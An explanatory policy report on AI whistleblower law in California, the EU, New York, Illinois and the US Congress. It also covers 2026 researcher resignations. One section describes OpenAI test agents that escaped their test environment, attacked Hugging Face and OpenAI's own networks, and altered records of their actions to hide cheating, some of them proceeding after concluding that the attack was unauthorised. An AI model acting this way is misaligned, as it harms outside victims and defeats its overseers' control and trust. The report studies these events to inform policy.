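SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
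- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

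The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will discourage employees from reporting dangers. An engineer may have good reason to think a model is dangerous without being able to estimate how many people it might hurt. Read literally, the law does not protect warnings about an accident that would kill 49 people, a model that causes hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a model that carries out a huge cyberattack on a person's instructions. The institute contrasts it with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

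Under SB 53, a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft of the bill, overstated this requirement when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the standard may not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk her job, because she would have to defend her estimate of the danger later against a company with more data and more experts.

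The whistleblower clause protects reports of danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before any harm occurs. The newspaper also reports that, outside the most extreme scenarios, the law protects warnings only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to confuse "catastrophic risk" with "critical safety incident." Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered and what companies must report to the state.

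In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the list. But an employee who had predicted the attack might not have been protected, because nobody is known to have been injured and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. She would have had a better case if she had argued that the same models could attack a hospital or a power grid. The federal standard of "substantial and specific danger" has no numerical minimum, as Sayidali and colleagues note.

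### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

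These duties go further than some of the companies' own policies. OpenAI's published procedure for AI safety concerns sets no deadline for feedback, but under SB 53 the company must provide monthly updates if a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The quarterly reports to directors should also make it harder for managers to suppress a complaint.

The law leaves much of the design of the reporting process to the companies. It does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company might put its own lawyers in charge. It also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often do so, especially if only a small group can use the channel.

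The institute also found that an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identified and dismissed her.

Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year. If it chooses the yearly notice, it must make sure employees acknowledge it. This modest requirement should help with the ignorance of reporting systems that AIWI found in its interviews.

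### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues her company under SB 53 must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to her punishment, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure.

Suppose a safety researcher reports a concern to the attorney general, and a month later the company dismisses her, saying her work was poor. If she can show that the report played some part, the company will need strong evidence for its explanation, such as critical performance reviews written before the report. This makes it easier to challenge an excuse invented afterward. It helps less with subtle retaliation, which remains hard to prove in the first place.

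She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be worth more to her than a payment years later, particularly if it let her keep her job while her equity continued to vest.

If a whistleblower wins a retaliation lawsuit, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees. The Institute for Law & AI says she could also receive damages. But the civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's rules on frameworks and incident reports. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the cost of a lawsuit and the bad publicity are much stronger deterrents than the penalty.

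The Tech Policy Press article *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies of its own. Other parts of California law may fill these gaps, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out how.

SB 53 also does not mention the cancellation of equity, as the San Francisco Public Press observes. It forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, and a company that cancelled a current employee's shares because she had contacted the attorney general would probably be retaliating illegally. Former employees, the people OpenAI's exit agreements silenced, are in a weaker position because the definition of a covered employee does not mention them. Even for current staff, the law does not ban non-disparagement clauses that apply only to public criticism.

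### Why the law is so narrow

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic harm and bad publicity that could follow if insiders revealed proprietary information. He thought that protecting too many people would lead to more abuse of the protections, and said his group had tried to balance public safety with the companies' concern for their trade secrets.

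The Institute for Law & AI accepts that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of a risk, so limiting the protection to them should also produce better-informed reports. A regulator with few AI specialists could waste a lot of time on complaints from people who had misunderstood a test.

Political caution probably also mattered. CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise that followed the veto of SB 1047 and relies on transparency rather than regulatory control. Wiener told fellow legislators it was a "light touch" bill. It is not clear who asked for the September amendments. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" before publicly supporting the law.

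Extending SB 53's protection to contractors would add little risk of a trade secret reaching a competitor, because the law protects reports to officials, not leaks, and exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general can pass these reports to other parts of government but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and national security. The argument about poorly informed reports is a stronger objection, but it doesn't justify excluding contractors who test models for a living.

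### First uses and proposed changes

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known, and it is disputed whether the law covers the safety staff OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. The state has not yet published figures on disclosures. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report need not count disclosures from other employees, so its totals may understate how many insiders came forward.

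Officials' power to act on a warning is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since made use of an older law. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). His office said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about such attacks. It also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. An insider's report could be especially useful in such a case.

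The attacks also led Newsom to reconsider the law. In September he asked state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reporting to more cases in which developers lose control of a model. In November a panel of four experts recommended protecting contractors and former employees as whistleblowers and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These changes would close two of the largest gaps in coverage but, as reported, would leave the $1 billion threshold in place. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

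### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Member states implement it through their own laws, so some details differ between countries. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Directive covers reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. Before then, it protected people who reported an AI company only if the report concerned an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

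The Directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and board members as well as employees, and it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives could matter because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The Directive protects reports of legal breaches, not of danger in general, but this limits employees less than it would have in the United States in 2024. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public safety. An employee who believes her company has ignored a serious danger can therefore often argue that it has also broken the law. She needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, but does not have to show that 50 people might die.

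Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. The Directive encourages employees to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and they do not fear retaliation, but it does not require this. An authority must normally tell the employee within three months what it has done or plans to do, or within six months in exceptional cases.

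Going to the press is normally the last step. OpenAI's policy summarises two of the grounds for doing so, inaction after a report and an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An employee who relies on the first ground must have reported to an authority, but need not have reported internally first. The Directive also lets employees go public immediately if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would be unlikely to work, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

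### The AI Office's reporting tool and the code of practice

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. Anyone professionally connected to the provider of such a model can use the tool. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office can then ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the whistleblower's identity. Members of the public can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

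For its first eight months, the tool offered whistleblowers confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act. The Commission acknowledged this openly, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* shows. An employee whose employer could guess her identity from her report had good reason to wait until the protection began. The AI Office started enforcing the Act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No enforcement case that began with a report through the tool is publicly known.

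An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the tool too, since her employer sells its models in Europe. But the AI Office could not easily protect her job, because the Directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, and SB 53 lists the attorney general and federal authorities, but not foreign regulators, as recipients. She would be safer sending the information to the California attorney general, or reporting to Brussels anonymously.

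The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to promote a healthy "risk culture". The chapter's examples of how to do this include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find, not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and using anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Because these are only examples, they protect employees less than the Directive does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

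### New York and Illinois

New York's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state relies on its existing employment law to protect whistleblowers. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and unlike California's law, it covers contractors. An AI worker in New York may therefore have better protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

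In September 2026 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists powers she could use without waiting for the RAISE Act, including data-security law and the federal law against computer hacking. On 17 November she announced a specialist AI enforcement unit, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports. Such a unit could help ensure that someone at the receiving office understands technical warnings, which otherwise achieve little.

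Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. Starting on 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must set up anonymous internal reporting channels and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a company has violated the new rules, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which could give employees another way to get a concern examined.

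New York City may go further by paying whistleblowers. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported that, at a hearing on 5 October 2026, the City Council considered a proposal by its speaker, Julie Menin, to give them part of the penalties recovered from AI companies. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* puts the share at 25%, payable to anyone whose complaint about a breach of city AI rules led to a recovery. A separate bill would protect employees and some contractors who report AI-related threats to public health or safety. None of these bills had become law by the hearing. The rewards might be small, because another bill in the package caps penalties at $25,000 per violation. A quarter of that is $6,250, so only a case with many violations could make up for lost equity. San Francisco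 probably could not copy the proposal for catastrophic risks, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage them.

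## The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect AI workers in every state when they report a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. Neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both pass it first.

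### Who could report what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any business, regardless of its size or how much computing power it uses. SB 53, by comparison, gives its new protection only to certain safety staff at companies that train very large models.

These workers could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at least state of the art.
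- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

William Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems. Under the bill, an engineer could report such a vulnerability without showing that anyone was likely to get hurt.

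For either kind of problem, the employee needs only to reasonably believe that it exists. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. She could report it inside the company to a supervisor or someone she reasonably believes has authority to deal with it. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

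It is less clear whether she could go to state officials, because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying that it must be federal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend naming state regulators and attorneys general in the bill. They work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, two organisations that support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it.

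### How a retaliation claim would work

An employee fired for making a report would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the existing procedure for aviation whistleblowers. The burdens of proof would be essentially the same as under SB 53.

If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, provided she had not caused the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that this would spare whistleblowers the long delays common in administrative cases.

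The bill lets an employee sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after she learns the key facts, with an absolute maximum of ten years. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and the aviation procedure normally allows only 90 days for that. The bill does not clearly replace this deadline, so a careful lawyer would tell her to meet it.

A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away. The company also could not force her into arbitration first, a private process that keeps many employment disputes out of public view.

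The bill offers whistleblowers no financial rewards (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). It also sets no fines, so a company that retaliated would pay only what it owed the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose adding fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

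### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a police chief had warned that too few officers were patrolling parks in Washington. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It thought the law should not protect warnings about harm that could occur only in speculative or improbable conditions.

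Under that approach, test logs showing a model repeatedly looking for a way out of its test environment would be good evidence of a specific danger. A general fear that AI might one day escape human control probably would not be enough. The standard would therefore protect an engineer with a worrying test result better than someone who shared the "Right to Warn" signatories' broad concern about extinction. However, Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic before an employee may speak.

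Federal employees are protected when they report a danger, but the bill would require AI workers to report a failure to respond appropriately to the danger. According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law uses this wording. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the failure to respond appropriately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They want Congress to delete this condition.

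That would be an improvement, though they somewhat overstate the burden. The reasonable-belief test applies to the whole definition of an AI violation, so an employee would need good reason to think the response was inadequate but would not have to prove it.

### One warning under three sets of rules

Suppose a safety engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco studies the logs from a model's security test. She concludes that the model could break out of its test environment and attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Nobody has broken a law yet. She tells the US Department of Justice, and the company fires her.

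Existing federal law would probably not protect the employee, because she works for a private company and is not reporting securities fraud. A criminal law forbids retaliation against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but she is reporting something that has not happened yet. Sayidali and colleagues call her position unclear, which seems fair because her lawyer might still find a federal law that the company had arguably broken.

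SB 53 would cover someone with her job, and it allows her to report to federal authorities such as the Justice Department. But an attack like the one in July would probably fall below the law's catastrophe threshold. The law would protect her only if she reasonably feared much greater harm, or believed the company had broken its transparency rules.

Under the federal bill, her job title would not matter, and there would be no minimum number of victims. Her case would be strong if her manager had ignored her warning and continued the test. If he had restricted the model's network access and added monitoring, she would need good reason to think these measures were not enough. Her case would be weakest if she had gone straight to the government, because the company could argue that it never had a chance to respond.

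She could avoid that difficulty if the same weakness would let someone steal the model, for example because the model could copy its weights to an outside server. That would arguably be an AI security vulnerability regardless of how the company responded.

| Rules | Would they protect her? | What decides it | If she were a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | Probably not | She works for a private company and is reporting a danger, not a crime or fraud | Probably not |
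| SB 53 | Only if the danger is very large | The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| The federal bill | Probably, if the company did too little | Her reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately | The same as for an employee |

### Silence agreements, outside testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the bill and related proposals, and think Congress could close each with tools it already uses elsewhere.

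The bill would help people only after they have disclosed something. A company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a protected disclosure, but it could still ask staff to sign one that appeared to forbid every outside report. OpenAI, for example, gave its exit agreements to departing staff whether or not they had reported anything, so a ban on retaliation might not have applied.

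The proposed remedy is a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes a silencing agreement itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty, many times what KBR and Monolith paid. But a similar rule for AI would need an agency to enforce it, and the bill gives the Department of Labor no power to fine a company over its contracts.

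The bill also leaves out people the AI company does not pay. Suppose a researcher at an outside evaluator discovers that an AI company has misrepresented her test results to a regulator. The bill would bar the evaluator from punishing her for reporting it, but the AI company could still cut off her access to its models. Unpaid academics and volunteer testers could lose access in the same way.

Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. This would protect most invited evaluators, though not independent researchers who test public models without permission. Companies would still need to be able to exclude people who misuse their access, so disputes would often be about why a company excluded someone.

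Equity is the remaining gap in the bill's protections. The bill forbids a company to discriminate against a whistleblower "in any other manner", including after the job has ended, so a court would probably treat cancelling her vested equity as retaliation, but she could not be certain. Unvested equity would be harder to recover, because courts often consider its value speculative.

Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. If an engineer earning that amount, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 excluding equity and $1.1 million including it.

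Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the Act stating that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation. That sentence should also mention exclusion from share sales, since OpenAI's documents showed that a company can make equity almost impossible to sell without cancelling it.

Luskin wants the bill to also cover breaches of a company's own safety rules, which would help employees with complaints such as that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so a breach of the safety framework that California requires would not count by itself.

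Visas may be just as important. Many employees of frontier AI companies are foreign nationals whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer. Winning in court several years later would do little for someone who had already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation if it was a response to a report. The government would then let the whistleblower stay and work for up to two years, or longer if her complaint was still pending.

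### Trade secrets, national security and vague wording

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast about the bill, that he saw no real downside to it except that it might not go far enough. But while California was drafting SB 53, AI companies objected that there was a risk to proprietary information. The same objection applies to the federal bill, which would cover many more people.

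Gantt replies that the bill protects more workers and more kinds of disclosure than California's law while still protecting employers' legitimate interests. The limited list of recipients supports the point about employers, because an employee who gave a training method to a newspaper or a competitor would have no protection. The reply is less convincing for disclosures to Congress, because an employee could send the same material to any of its 535 voting members, and the bill has no rules on how their offices should store it. Congress could require secure handling without protecting fewer people.

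Employees who disclose trade secrets also face a legal risk. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not change the existing federal immunity from trade-secret claims, which covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. An employer might therefore argue that an engineer acted unlawfully by disclosing secret test results to show a danger that broke no law. A short amendment extending the immunity to every report the bill protects would remove this doubt.

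National security is a reason both to encourage reports and to control who sees them. A detailed account of how someone could steal a model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but if staff are afraid to report the weakness, the company may never fix it. In Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI calls the bill a "safety valve" that would get such concerns to regulators before harm occurred. That is a good argument for protecting confidential reports, but not for protecting every public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure in some emergencies, but would exclude classified information.

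The bill's wording could also be criticized as too broad. It has five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, one of which covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". The bill excludes common commercial products containing AI, such as word processors, but it could cover a retailer that used AI to schedule its staff. Such a retailer might worry that ordinary employment disputes would become federal whistleblower cases.

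The National Law Review article on the bill answers critics by noting that Congress has passed similar laws unanimously or without controversy, most recently for people who report tax violations. This precedent is reassuring about the procedure, but tax law defines violations much more clearly. A better answer is that falling under the bill's broad definition of AI would not be enough to win a case. The retailer's employee would still need to report a breach of federal law, a weakness that exposed state-of-the-art technology to theft, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger.

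### Progress in Congress

Anger over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI workers needed new protection, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Three Republican senators (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz) sponsored the bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, sponsored a matching bill in the House.

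The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the labour committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. The groups listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* include whistleblower organisations, AI safety groups, consumer advocates and the National Employment Law Project. A year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still showed no action after the referral.

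Meanwhile, some in Washington wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups objected that this would remove safety standards that states had adopted because Congress had not acted.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, which gave the amendment a better chance of reaching a vote. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but the original AI Whistleblower Protection Act already covered independent contractors. They also report that a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, contains whistleblower protections, which they support with more reservations.

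In late September, Grassley tried to speed up his bill by asking the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and it is not publicly clear who objected. Mark Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a different AI safety bill that week, which Warner had sponsored (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month. Neither account establishes that Cruz opposed Grassley's bill.

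The failure is also weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. Senators from both parties used the same procedure to block many bills before the election, including one on children's online safety, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and much of the debate over its AI provisions concerned chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It was unclear whether the final text would include the whistleblower amendment. If it does not, and Grassley's own bill lapses, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the new Congress.

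## Researchers who resigned and warned the public in 2026

Two researchers left frontier AI companies with public warnings in February 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two more prominent resignations followed in the autumn. By then, anyone who warned that companies might lose control of their models could cite the July attack as an example.

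### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. The main attack lasted from 8 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and were still breaking into OpenAI's own networks on 19 July.

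The public first learned of the attack on 16 July from the victim, Hugging Face. The company did not know who was responsible, though its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said it had suspected a frontier lab, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement and called the attack unprecedented.

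No whistleblower is known to have been involved. The internal team that noticed the agents' internet access in late May had also seen an agent using a message board the agents had improvised. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled an outage the agents caused in early July did not know about the board. The information did not reach the people who needed it, although on the public evidence nobody suppressed a warning. Whistleblower law does little to fix this kind of communication failure.

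Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objected to headlines that called the agents "rogue". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that they had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. He was right that nothing suggested hostility, but he spoke before investigators reported that agents had tampered with records of their own actions to hide the cheating. Some agents had also reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and a system that goes ahead after concluding this is dangerous whatever its motive.

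About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned in the week of 9 February. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), he posted a two-page letter with footnotes on X, warning that "the world is in peril". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* observed that he did not give a specific reason for leaving. Without an example, readers could not tell whether he had seen a dangerous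 decision or the ordinary compromises of a large organisation.

Sharma said he planned to study poetry, move back to Britain and become "invisible" for a while. PC Gamer mocked the letter's vagueness and wondered whether his shares had just vested. No public evidence shows whether they had. Even if he had waited for them to vest, that would show only that leaving cost him less. The letter's lack of detail is a better reason to give it little weight.

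Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and explained why in a guest essay for the New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and she thought a business built on advertising would have an incentive to use this information to influence them. Scripps News quotes her view that the erosion of OpenAI's principles to increase engagement "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond to the broadcaster's request for comment.

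Hitzig's warning was narrower than Sharma's and easier to assess. She described a mechanism and cited Facebook as a precedent, and outsiders can watch whether ChatGPT changes in the way she feared. But her warning was a prediction about incentives, and her essay, as reported, did not reveal a decision that OpenAI had hidden. Neither she nor Sharma is publicly known to have given up equity.

### Jacob Coxon

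On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself, and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives".

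*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but believed they had to build the technology first because no competitor would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

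The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. This greatly limits what he could testify to, but it also makes him more believable, because he could easily have hinted at misconduct. However, he had spent only four months at Anthropic, and his job was to make models more capable, so he may not have been well placed to notice a weakened safety test.

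Some public evidence supports his description of a race. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. Two days later, by its own account, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. But both companies had slowed some of their work after the attacks. Mint reported that Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate and thought even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

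Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. The amount he gave up is not public, but Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo had risked losing equity he had already earned so that he could criticise OpenAI. Coxon, by contrast, kept the equity he had earned in his previous job at OpenAI.

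Coxon's sacrifice matters because many people suspect that talk of human extinction is marketing, since it makes a company's products sound extraordinarily powerful. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic, which is a good answer where Anthropic is concerned. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility. He therefore probably believed his forecast, but that does not show it is right.

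His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Neither company immediately commented, although Anthropic had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

### Employees who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems act as people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

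Hubinger's percentage got much of the attention, but it is a personal estimate that nobody can verify. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger is more pessimistic than this comparison suggests, because his estimate covered one decade and the survey questions had no deadline. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence, because he runs the work he was describing.

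Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also agreed, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that employees' worry tended to increase with seniority, and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. As evidence for his warning, he cited recent incidents in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments. The companies had already published these incidents, so he did not need to disclose anything confidential.

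Zvi Mowshowitz credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people begin to say publicly what they already thought because others have done so. Coxon's resignation clearly prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak. But many of their colleagues had already spoken in July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

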